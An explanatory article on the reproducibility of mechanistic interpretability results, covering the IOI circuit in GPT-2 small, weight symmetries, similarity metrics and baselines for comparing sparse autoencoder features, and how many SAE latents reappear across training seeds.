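# Do interpretability findings hold across random seeds, checkpoints and model families?

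## What can vary when an interpretability analysis is repeated, and why does it matter?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers explain what a trained neural network does by finding the internal parts responsible for some behaviour, describing what each part contributes, and checking the description by interfering with the parts and watching the output. They usually do this on one network. But training begins with random numbers, as do many of the tools for studying networks. Repeating a study might therefore give a different answer, even when nobody has made a mistake.

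*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is a well-known analysis of how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, does one narrow task. The model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). On 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced most of this ability to 26 components called attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups. One group detects that "John" has appeared twice. A later group uses that signal to steer attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads near the end of the model copy the remaining name into the prediction. The evidence came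 from causal tests, in which Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with what the same head produces on a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how far the model's preference for "Mary" fell.

In their abstract they took the result as evidence that "a mechanistic understanding of large ML models is feasible". One worked example can support that modest claim. The experiments on GPT-2 small can't show whether language models in general finish such sentences with name movers, because they all concern one set of weights. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this as normal in the field. Most circuit studies look at a single model, often at a single point in its training. When someone finds a circuit in GPT-2 small, nobody typically knows whether it also exists in the next size up, in a copy trained from another seed, or earlier in the same run.

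### The objects of study

GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token in a text. For each position in the text, an attention head computes how much weight to give each earlier position and copies information from those positions accordingly. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. Researchers refer to them by layer and head number, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. Each head adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers use as input.

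A feature is a direction in activation space that represents one property of the input, such as "this text is in French". Researchers can find one by training a probe, a small classifier (often just a weighted sum) that learns from labelled examples to predict a chosen property from the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions without labels and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has an encoder vector that determines how strongly it is active and a decoder vector that gives the direction it adds to the rebuilt activation.

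A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a task. The size of the components varies between studies. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) built circuits out of features and the weights between them in *Zoom In*, an essay on image-recognition networks, whereas Wang and colleagues worked with whole attention heads.

### What a rerun can change

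| What changes | What stays fixed | What a disagreement would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis seed (the random start of the tool) | The model and the data | The tool's answer depends partly on its own starting point |
| Analysis data (the prompts or texts fed to the model) | The model and the tool | The finding belongs to those inputs |
| Training seed (the random start of the model) | Architecture, training data, recipe | The mechanism is an accident of one training run |
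| Checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) | The training run | The mechanism belongs to one stage of training |
| Model family (such as Pythia, Llama or Gemma) | The task under study | The mechanism depends on architecture, data or recipe |

Repeating an analysis with a new seed tests only the analysis tool. Biderman and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with different starting weights can learn different features, and in one Llama model two such SAEs shared only about 30% of their features. Because both were trained on the same model, the difference must come from the SAEs.

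The analysis data is easier to overlook because it involves no seed. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small got 79.7% of its IOI prompts right, compared with the 99.3% above. The weights were the same, but the prompts were different and the scoring probably was too, since the higher figure only measures how often one name outranks the other. When Wang and colleagues switched heads off, they also had to choose what to replace them with. Zeros gave noisy results. Averages over IOI sentences would have preserved the information that a name occurs twice, which is true of all those sentences, so a head that supplies this information could have seemed to do nothing. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names.

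Retraining a model with a new seed changes its initial weights and often the order of its training texts. If a circuit found in the original model is missing from the retrained model, then the architecture and dataset did not make it inevitable. But researchers also have to rerun the circuit search on the second model, and usually have to choose prompts again, so the results may differ because of the new prompts or randomness in the search. A difference between two models therefore means little until someone has measured how much two searches on the same model differ.

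Each checkpoint in a training run develops from the one before, so agreement among a hundred checkpoints is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred separate runs. Checkpoints can still show when a mechanism forms and whether it lasts. Switching model families changes the most at once, since architecture, training text, tokenization and length of training all differ. Agreement across families is therefore strong evidence, but disagreement is hard to trace to a cause.

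### Why networks from different seeds differ at all

Training data do not uniquely determine a network's weights. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) explain in their survey, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, that large sets of weight settings produce the same outputs. Much of this redundancy comes from symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the network's function unchanged.

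The simplest symmetry is reordering the hidden units. Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units. Unit 1 computes max(0, x), unit 2 computes max(0, −x), and the output is unit 1 plus three times unit 2. If the two units swap positions and keep their incoming and outgoing weights, the network gives the same output as before for every input, but "unit 2" now responds to positive numbers instead of negative ones.

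The same holds at any width. Write a network with one hidden layer as f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where σ applies the same function to each unit separately. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector, and replace W₁ by PW₁, b₁ by Pb₁ and W₂ by W₂Pᵀ. Since σ treats all units alike, σ(Pz) = Pσ(z), and the new network computes W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. PᵀP is the identity matrix, so this equals f(x). In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) report that a small network with three layers of 512 units has 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent orderings, compared with an upper estimate of 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe. They note that which of these versions a training run reaches depends only on the random seed.

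Attention heads can also be reordered within a layer without changing its output, because the layer sums their outputs. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, concludes that even when two models share an architecture and training data, there is no intrinsic reason to expect the head in a given slot in layer 3 to do the same job in both. A claim like "head 9.9 moves names" therefore has to be restated more generally, as "some head in the later layers moves names", before it can carry over to another seed.

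Transformers also have continuous symmetries, which Li and Shen (2026) describe in detail in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. Multiplying a head's query matrix by any invertible matrix M and its key matrix by the inverse transpose of M leaves the attention scores unchanged, though some ways of encoding word position restrict the choice of M. Rotating the whole residual stream also leaves the model's output unchanged, as long as the scale factors of the normalisation layers are first folded into the neighbouring weights and every layer then reads and writes in the rotated coordinates. Rotation is the bigger problem for studying features, because the direction that represents "French" in one model can't be interpreted in another until someone works out how the two coordinate systems relate.

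Li and Shen have the most direct evidence on whether two training runs of a language model produce relabelled copies of one network. They blended the weights of two separately trained models in varying proportions and measured the loss barrier, which is the highest prediction error along the way minus the average error of the two originals. For Pythia models with 160 million parameters (weights), the barrier was 6.28 when they blended the raw weights and 0.18 after they searched for the symmetry transformations that best aligned the two models. At a billion parameters, it fell from 4.60 to 0.23. OLMo models with 7 billion parameters kept a significantly higher barrier than Pythia models of similar size.

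So a large part of the difference between two Pythia runs looks like a difference of coordinates, but it is less clear how reassuring that is. The search tuned its transformations directly to lower the error of the blends, and a method that needed less compute and only compared weights barely helped (6.04 at 160 million parameters). A low barrier also shows only that the blended model predicts text about as well as its parents, which could still have used somewhat different circuits. The architecture doesn't guarantee a low barrier either. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed solutions that no reordering of units can connect through a low-error path, and concluded that ordinary training methods happen to favour solutions that do connect.

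### The universality hypothesis

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tested whether separate training runs converge. They trained four image classifiers with the same architecture from different random starts. Accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%, so performance did not reveal any internal differences. They then fed all four networks the same images and correlated the activity of individual units across networks. In the first layer, some units in one network had a counterpart in another with a correlation close to 1, but for others the best match reached only about 0.3.

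They found that a core set of features recurred in both networks, while rarer features appeared in one and had no single matching unit in the other. They also found groups of units that covered the same small subspace in both networks, although the individual units did not correspond. Comparing subspaces would therefore show agreement where a unit-by-unit comparison would report disagreement.

Five years later Olah and colleagues gave the idea its usual name, universality, and stated it more broadly: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." This was the last of three claims they labelled speculative. As evidence, they showed units that detect curves in four image architectures, along with units that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture. They had also seen both kinds form in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual objects. They called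 this evidence anecdotal. They also objected to the earlier correlation studies because two units can correlate strongly and still detect different things. For example, a detector of fur and a detector of dogs' bodies will often fire on the same picture. They thought a proper demonstration would first establish what a set of features detects and then show the same pattern of weights joining them in many models.

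Olah and colleagues described how universality would affect interpretability research. If it were true in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and recognise its entries in each new model. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to choose a handful of socially important models, study each one from scratch, and "hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues compared this second case to anatomy in a world where every animal species had unrelated organs, and people would study only humans and perhaps a few domestic animals. They also allowed for intermediate cases, in which some lessons transfer.

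As they worded it, the hypothesis covers several of the reruns in the table at once. It could hold across training seeds and fail across families, or hold for curve detectors in early layers and fail for anything more abstract. Evidence for one of these versions gives little support to the others.

### Claims about one model and claims about a population

Trott borrows two terms from psychology to distinguish claims about an individual case (idiographic) from claims about a population (nomothetic). For him, the individual is a "model instance", determined by its architecture, initial weights and training data. He argues that interpretability research mostly aims at nomothetic claims but studies whichever instances are available. He compares this to cognitive science, which drew conclusions about human minds from samples made up largely of English speakers in industrialised Western countries.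 Researchers have not settled what a representative sample of language models would be.

Which reruns matter depends on the claim. If a developer wants to know whether its deployed model contains a certain circuit, reruns with different analysis seeds and analysis data are crucial, but reruns on a model trained from another seed are irrelevant. A claim that transformers in general resolve indirect objects in a certain way also requires reruns on other models, including those trained from different seeds.

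Trott argues that generalisation would still matter even if automated tools soon let researchers analyse every new model, because people would want to know what makes two models alike. Automation also makes the analysis seed matter more, because an automatic search is worth running on every model only if it gives the same result when repeated on the same model.

Biderman and colleagues add that comparing across seeds is a theoretical commitment, since it treats whatever differs between runs as noise. They advise describing mechanisms at a level that stays constant across runs, which for them rules out claims like "Neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects." This advice is sound but incomplete, because a vague enough description will hold in every run. For example, "Some part of the network picks out the right name" is true of every model that can do the task, but it doesn't explain how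 any of them does it.

### Models made for comparison

These tests need models that differ in only one respect, and a few groups have deliberately trained such models. Stanford CRFM (2021), the Center for Research on Foundation Models, released five GPT-2 small and five GPT-2 medium models with different seeds and more than 600 checkpoints per run, under the project name Mistral (unrelated to the French company). According to Stanford CRFM's *Download Models*, the training text was OpenWebText, a public imitation of OpenAI's unreleased dataset, so comparing the five models of either size isolates the training seed, while comparing them with OpenAI's own GPT-2 also changes the data. MultiBERTs, which Sellam and colleagues published in 2022, is a similar set of models for BERT, an older text encoder from Google. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, is a suite of models in graded sizes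 with 154 checkpoints of each. Van der Wal and colleagues (2025) extended it with PolyPythias, which adds nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of 45 runs and about 7,000 new checkpoints. Trott has already used PolyPythias to show that heads attending to the previous token appear at a consistent time in training but in less consistent places. LAION's *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01* lists Pythia, PolyPythias and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, among the projects that have a fully open training pipeline and provide intermediate checkpoints.

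The models in the seed collections are small by current standards. The largest has 410 million parameters in PolyPythias and 355 million in Stanford's set. Most models have neither alternative seeds nor checkpoints available, as Trott concedes. The models that exist also reflect particular research and commercial interests, so they are a poor sample of the models that someone could have trained.

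## How do researchers decide that two features or circuits are the same?

To compare two SAEs or two models, researchers need a matching, which is a rule for pairing the units of one with those of the other, and a score for how similar the paired units are. They can't pair SAE latents by number, because each SAE orders its latents arbitrarily, so latent 12 in one has no particular relation to latent 12 in another. The same two SAEs can look mostly alike under one choice of rule and score and mostly different under another.

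### Features in one activation space

The simplest comparison is between two SAEs that differ only in analysis seed. Both reconstruct activations from the same layer of the same model, so their decoder vectors lie in the same space and researchers can compare them directly. The usual score is cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, perpendicular vectors score 0 and opposite vectors score −1.

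Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, define when two SAEs fully agree. Let the columns of matrices A and A′ be the decoder vectors of the two SAEs. The dictionaries are equivalent if A′ = APD, where the permutation matrix P reorders the latents and the diagonal matrix D rescales them. Rescaling is allowed because doubling a decoder vector and halving its activation leaves the SAE's output unchanged. Real SAEs only approximate this equivalence, so researchers measure how close they come.

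Suppose each SAE has three latents, with these cosines between them:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Maximum-cosine matching pairs every latent in A with the most similar latent in B, even if that latent is already matched. A1 and A2 both match B1, A3 matches B3, and the average cosine is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.30)/3, or 0.72. Two of the three pairs exceed 0.7, a common cut-off for calling two latents the same. One-to-one matching uses each latent in B only once and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity. A2 now matches B2 at 0.60, the average falls to 0.62, and only one pair exceeds the cut-off. Researchers usually find this pairing with the Hungarian algorithm, whose running time grows with the cube of the number of latents. For SAEs with 65,536 latents, one comparison took Song and colleagues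 a few hours.

Both answers are defensible. If A splits a property between two latents where B has only one, maximum-cosine matching shows that both of A's latents resemble a latent in B, and one-to-one matching shows that B has no separate counterpart for the second. The two rules' results differ much less in real SAEs than in this example. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that on GPT-2 the two rules matched sets of latents that overlapped by about 98%. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that on a Pythia model maximum-cosine averages were only slightly higher than one-to-one averages.

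Song and colleagues turn one-to-one matching into a single score, the Pairwise Dictionary Mean Correlation Coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries with F latents each,

PW-MCC(A, A′) = (1/F) · max over σ of Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, a′σ(i))|

where σ runs through all one-to-one pairings. Despite the name, the score averages cosines between decoder vectors and involves no correlation between activations. The absolute value makes opposite vectors count as identical. That suits methods whose coefficients can be negative, but SAE latents are normally zero or positive, so two latents with opposite decoder vectors would push an activation in opposite directions. An average can also hide a lot. A PW-MCC of 0.8 could mean that every latent has a partner at 0.8, or that four fifths match perfectly and the rest not at all. Song and colleagues therefore also break the score down by how often latents are active.

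Gerasimov and colleagues score each latent separately instead. They train N + 1 SAEs with different seeds, pick one as the anchor, and record how often each of its latents has a close match in the others:

p̂ᵢ = (1/N) · Σₖ 1[maxⱼ cos(eᵢ⁽⁰⁾, eⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾) ≥ θ]

Here eᵢ⁽⁰⁾ is the decoder vector of latent i in the anchor, eⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the decoder vector of latent j in SAE k, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They set the threshold θ to 0.7 and call this estimate the reappearance probability. A latent is stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

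Their main experiment had 96 SAEs, which gives 95 comparisons per latent, enough to estimate each probability to within about ten percentage points. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same threshold, but its main experiments have only two comparison SAEs. It labels latents that reappear in both as stable and those that reappear in neither as unstable, and leaves the rest unlabeled. These labels are rough, since a latent with a true reappearance rate of 60% would be labeled stable 36% of the time and unstable 16% of the time.

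The cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 is a convention. It corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so matched latents can still have real differences. Matching at this threshold is also not transitive across SAEs. If latent a has a similarity of exactly 0.7 with b, and b has 0.7 with c, then a and c can be perpendicular.

Song and colleagues had an automated system describe each latent in a matched pair, then asked a language model to rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 1 to 10. Higher cosines went with more similar descriptions. Pairs with cosines between 0.58 and 1 averaged 8.28, pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.12, and pairs around 0.1 averaged 1.71. But each average is based on 20 sampled pairs, and the top group covers too wide a range of cosines to show whether anything changes at 0.7.

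Researchers also have to decide which latents to count. Some latents collapse during training or never become active, and including them lowers the percentage that have a match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a latent as alive only if the cosine similarity between its encoder and decoder vectors is above 0.1. It also reports a stricter count of "shared features", which includes a latent only if one-to-one matching gives it the same partner with encoder vectors as with decoder vectors, and both cosine similarities are above 0.7. Two percentages of "features in common" may therefore define both the numerator and the denominator differently.

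### How much similarity chance alone produces

A similarity score needs a null baseline, the score that unrelated objects would get under the same measure. For decoder vectors, the natural baseline uses a dictionary of random directions.

If the first axis of the space points along a decoder vector, the cosine between that vector and a random unit vector is the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of the random vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The cosine has mean 0 by symmetry, so its standard deviation is 1/√d. In high dimensions, its distribution is nearly normal.

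Now search F random vectors for the best match. A normal variable exceeds t standard deviations with a probability of roughly e^(−t²/2), so about F·e^(−t²/2) of the F cosines will do so. The largest lies near the point where this number falls to one, which is t = √(2 ln F). Multiplying by the standard deviation gives

largest cosine expected by chance ≈ √(2 ln F / d).

For an SAE with F = 16,384 latents on GPT-2 small, where d = 768, the best accidental match for a single latent has a cosine similarity of about √(2 ln F / d) = √(19.4/768), or 0.16. This approximation is slightly too high, and a finer one gives about 0.14. Replacing F by F² gives the best accidental match among all 268 million pairs of latents from two such dictionaries, which is still only about 0.22. *Outperforming Word2Vec on Analogy Tasks with Random Projections* (2014) uses the same property of high-dimensional spaces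 to calculate how many random vectors a system can hold before any two become confusingly similar.

A cosine of 0.7 is therefore far beyond coincidence in GPT-2, but it may not be in a small space. Song and colleagues tested PW-MCC on artificial data with 16 known features in 8 dimensions. The dictionary of a TopK SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of its most active latents for each input, matched the true features with a score of 0.97. A standard SAE scored 0.63. The formula gives a chance level of 0.83, which is too high because the normal approximation is inaccurate in so few dimensions. Calculating chance directly gives 0.6 to 0.7 for the best match, depending on whether opposite directions count, and about 0.6 for the average under one-to-one matching. So the TopK SAE did recover the features, but the standard SAE's score is barely better than that of 16 random vectors.

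*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu) derives the baseline more exactly, and its predictions are within 0.03% of the values for actual random dictionaries in 128 to 1,024 dimensions. In a small model with 128 dimensions, the average maximum cosine was 0.73, which is 2.44 times the random level. Such ratios also need care when compared across models, because the highest possible ratio depends on the baseline. Perfect agreement would be about 3.3 times chance in that model and more than six times chance in the GPT-2 example.

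Each score needs its own baseline because an average maximum cosine, a one-to-one average and a share above 0.7 have different chance levels. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* makes this a rule for benchmarks. It reports that in short training runs, an SAE's reconstruction of activations can appear to have converged while the similarity between seeds is still within 1.5% of the random level.

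Random directions are an easy baseline to beat, though, because they spread evenly over the whole space, whereas trained decoder vectors favour the directions in which activations vary most. If the vectors in the GPT-2 example effectively occupied only 400 of the 768 dimensions, the chance level would rise from 0.16 to 0.22. A score above the baseline can also be an artefact of training. When Liu reset inactive latents during training, a common technique, the similarity between seeds jumped to 0.888 at the tenth pass through the data and later fell below that of SAEs trained without resets. Liu attributes the jump to the training procedure rather than to anything the SAEs had learned.

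### Direction, activity and effect

Decoder cosines ignore when latents are active, and two latents can agree in direction but not in activity, or the other way round. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, distinguish three kinds of similarity. Decoder similarity is the cosine already described. Activation similarity compares how active two latents j and k are over a body of text. If hⱼ and hₖ are their activation strengths and E is an average over the text, it equals

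E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] · E[hₖ²]).

To compute the causal similarity of two latents, researchers remove each latent's contribution from the model's activation, record how the model's output changes, and take the cosine between the two sets of changes.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder and activation similarity can disagree completely, even when both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly. Two latents may write in the same direction but never be active on the same token, which gives a decoder similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0. Two others may always be active together but write in perpendicular directions, which reverses the scores. Milder disagreements arise when one SAE splits a feature that the other represents with a single latent. If the feature is split into four latents that share the single latent's decoder vector and each cover a quarter of its activity,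 each of the four has a decoder similarity of 1 with the single latent but an activation similarity of √(1/4), or 0.5.

Causal similarity is closer to what most people want to know, but it also depends on the latents being active together. If the rest of the network behaves like a fixed linear map, causal similarity equals activation similarity times the cosine between the two latents' effects on the output. Latents that are never active on the same token therefore score zero, even if both would change the output in the same way.

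*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) suggests that a good geometric match often isn't enough to show that two features are the same. Using Meta's image model DINOv2, it directly tests whether the effect of ablating (removing) a feature in one SAE carries over to the feature's match in another. At one layer, 208 of 512 strong matches failed this test. Strong matches still did far better than arbitrary ones, since none of 4,608 pairs passed after the researchers shuffled the pairings.

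Activation similarity also depends on the text. Suvorikova and colleagues compared the same SAEs of a tiny language model on two sets of children's stories, one about animals and one about families. They weighted each latent by its average squared activation, called its energy. Then they distributed the energy of one SAE's latents over those of the other so that the average dissimilarity between paired latents was as low as possible. This average was 2.6% higher on the family stories. Without the weighting, the evidence for any difference between the topics was weak.

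This method also allows partial matches, unlike a rule that labels two latents either the same or different. Two SAEs each had a latent most active on "mom", "dad" and "my". On the family stories, 98.75% of the first latent's energy went to the second, but this accounted for only 54.76% of the second latent's energy. The second latent therefore captured nearly all of the first but also covered other material.

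### Features in different models

Researchers can't meaningfully compare decoder vectors directly when they come from different models. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions and Pythia-160M's have 768, so the cosine between their decoder vectors is undefined. Two seeds of one architecture have the same number of dimensions, but each training run can produce a different rotation of the space. Researchers instead run both models on the same text and compare the resulting activations, or they compare the overall geometry of the two activation spaces.

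| Method | How it works | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Activation correlation | Correlates the activity of one latent in each model over the same tokens | What the latents do to the output, and the difference between properties that tend to occur together |
| Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) | Keeps the main directions of each space, finds the combinations in each that correlate best with each other, and averages those correlations | How large the retained directions are, since stretching or skewing them changes nothing |
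| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | Measures the distance between every two items within each space, then correlates the two lists of distances | Where items lie in absolute terms and, with a rank correlation, everything about the distances except their order |
| Centred kernel alignment (CKA) | Compares two tables of activations on the same inputs (formula below) | Rotation, overall scale, and most of what happens in directions with little variance |
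| Stitching | Feeds the early layers of one model into the later layers of another through a small trained connecting layer | How much of the work the connecting layer does itself |

Linear CKA compares two models' activation matrices, X and Y, which have one row per input and the average of each column subtracted. The score is ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Directions with large variance dominate these sums, so a feature that appears in one sentence out of ten thousand could be missing from one model and barely change the score. Stitching is the only method in the table that tests whether a working network can use the other model's activations. If the stitched network predicts text well, the early layers supply the information the later layers need, but the two models may have originally stored it in different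 forms.

Researchers can combine individual and whole-space comparisons. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired each SAE latent in one language model with the latent in another whose activity correlated most with its own. This requires models with the same tokenizer, so that both process the same tokens. They then arranged the decoder vectors in matching order and applied SVCCA and RSA to test whether latents that are active on the same tokens also have the same geometric relations to one another. As a null baseline, they shuffled the pairing and recalculated the scores.

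Before scoring, they dropped pairs whose latents responded mainly to punctuation, line breaks or padding, and kept only pairs that shared at least one keyword among their five most activating tokens. Removing the punctuation-like pairs raised the scores significantly. Such filters are reasonable because some latents will have no real partner, and forcing a match adds noise. But the result describes only the latents that passed the filter, which may be a small part of each dictionary and unusually easy to match. The shuffled baseline is also easy to beat. With many pairs, even a weak correspondence will be statistically distinguishable from none, so a low p-value does not mean the two spaces are nearly the same. How far different models converge is a separate dispute that depends partly on these choices of measure.

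### Circuits

The simplest way to compare two circuits is to count the parts they share. The Jaccard index divides the number of components in both circuits by the number in at least one. Suppose two searches on GPT-2 small each return 26 attention heads, and 20 of those heads are in both results. The results contain 32 different heads in total, so the index is 20/32, or 0.63. Two random sets of 26 from the model's 144 heads would share about five, for an index of about 0.10. Researchers also apply the index to edges, the connections between components. There are many more possible edges than heads, so overlap by chance is usually lower.

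The index weights every component equally, so missing the most important head lowers the score no more than missing a marginal one. Differences in size also lower the score. A 13-head circuit entirely inside a 26-head circuit scores 0.5, even though both searches found all 13 heads. The index only makes sense when the same position holds the same component in both circuits, as in repeated searches on one model. Between models trained from different seeds, a low index could mean only that equivalent heads are in different positions.

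Researchers can instead compare what the circuits do. They might check whether each circuit can perform the task when the rest of the model is disabled, or whether each contains a head with a certain behaviour. Trott treats shared function as one of five "axes of correspondence" between mechanisms in different models. He took the idea from neurophysiology, where researchers classify cells by function, gene expression, timing and connections even though no two brains are wired identically.

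Trott illustrates the axes with induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in a text and "Harry" appears again, an induction head raises the probability that "Potter" comes next. It relies on a previous-token head, which stores, at the position of "Potter", the information that "Harry" came just before. At the second "Harry", the induction head uses that information to locate "Potter" and copy it into the prediction.

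- **Functional** correspondence means that components in both models do the same job. Researchers have found heads that meet the definition of an induction head in models of various sizes.
- **Developmental** correspondence means that the components form at similar points in training. Induction heads follow similar trajectories across models, and Trott cites evidence that several kinds of specialised circuit begin to form after roughly 2 to 10 billion tokens.
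- **Positional** correspondence concerns location, either absolute (always layer 3) or relative (always about halfway up). Induction heads tend to appear at similar relative depths.
- **Relational** correspondence means that the components interact with others in the same way. An induction head works with a previous-token head in an earlier layer.
- **Configurational** correspondence means that the components occupy a similar region of weight space or activation space. Trott does not claim this for induction heads.

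Induction heads meet four of the five criteria, but the four are not independent evidence. As Trott says, the relational structure is part of the definition, so any circuit that qualifies will have it. Induction heads are also an unusually favourable case. Their function concerns the tokens themselves and directly helps predict the next one, so training favours it in almost any language model. A circuit for a concept researchers defined in advance in human terms might do worse on every criterion.

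Trott accepts much of the objection that only function should matter when comparing circuits. He thinks functional correspondence is probably the only axis strictly necessary for saying that two circuits implement the same function, and he compares this to evolution, where different systems often reach the same result in different ways. But he argues that the other axes are still informative. For example, a mechanism might form earlier in larger models, and comparing function alone would not reveal this effect of size on learning. Agreement on several axes should also make researchers more confident that they are looking at the same mechanism.

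The reply is stronger once we ask how broadly "function" is defined. One model might complete the sentence about John and Mary by detecting the repeated name and suppressing it, while another might search directly for the name that occurs only once. Both circuits answer "Mary", so they have the same function at the level of the task, but their individual heads do different things and depend on one another in different ways. Someone who wanted to disable the behaviour would have to intervene in different places in each model.

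## Do sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds find the same features?

Researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a language model only once and study the latents it learns. Early results suggested that one run was enough. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, two earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that SAEs trained from different seeds shared more than 90% of their latents. One of the two, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), describes its training runs as robust across two seeds. Changing the seed in that study changed both the SAE's initial weights and its training text.

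Paulo and Belrose varied only the initial weights and found much less agreement. In the final version of their work, published at ICLR 2026, they trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the sixth feedforward block of Pythia-160M. (A feedforward block is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately.) They used the same 8 billion tokens of Pythia's training text, in the same order, for both SAEs.

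They used the strict test from the last section, which counts a latent as shared only if the encoder and decoder matchings both pair it with the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents by this test.

The similarities formed two clusters, one of close counterparts and one of poor matches, so the 0.7 cut-off is less arbitrary than it might have been. The choice of cut-off still matters, because the average similarity was 0.72 when the two matchings agreed on a partner, so many of these pairs must have fallen just short. The average was 0.33 when the matchings disagreed, about twice what random directions would give in Pythia's 768 dimensions.

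Paulo and Belrose used seven more SAEs to check whether the unmatched latents appeared in other runs. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each run, only about 1% would have remained unmatched, so some latents must be much more likely to reappear than others. The unmatched share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levels off above zero. This suggests that some latents would never have a counterpart, although nine runs are few for such an extrapolation.

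Paulo and Belrose called these latents "orphans" in their preprint and "unpaired" in the final version. To test whether latents were interpretable, they had a Llama model describe what activates each one, based on text samples. The model then used only the description to guess which of 200 other passages would activate the latent. Half of them did, and the guesses were right 72% of the time on average. Latents that appeared in more runs scored higher on average, but many that appeared in only one run also scored well, so unpaired latents are not simply noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and guesses from its description were right 86.5% of the time. Its assigned partner in the other SAE, with a cosine of 0.10, seemed to respond to short fragments inside longer words, and guesses from that description were right only 56% of the time. Paulo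 and Belrose picked such examples for their contrast, so the examples show that interpretable unpaired latents exist but not how common they are. Even so, a researcher who finds no latent for a concept in one SAE can't conclude that the model doesn't represent it.

### Size and shared starting points

Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each shared only 30% of them on Llama 3 8B, the largest model they tested. On Pythia, agreement fell when they added latents or let more be active at once, and it rose with longer training. It was roughly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. They concluded that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale".

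Later results are less regular, with the effect of dictionary size depending on the model and layer. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the dictionary size on three models and counted a latent as unstable if it reappeared in at most 5% of other runs. In layer 4 of GPT-2, the unstable share fell from 21.9% to 8.8% when the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents. In layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the same change raised it from 6.2% to 46.8%. Gemma-2-2B is much larger than both of these models, but its unstable share never exceeded 4.2%, so SAEs trained on a large model aren't necessarily unstable.

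SAEs can also learn similar features because they started from the same weights. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed. Other researchers had used these SAEs to match latents between adjacent layers of Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose think the success of that matching probably depended on the common seed.

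### Which latents reappear

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, kept 64 active per token, and read a billion tokens in the same order as the others. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few latents were close to this average. About 52% were stable, which means they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable. (Another of their tables gives 45% and 8% for the same layer and dictionary size, so these shares are approximate.)

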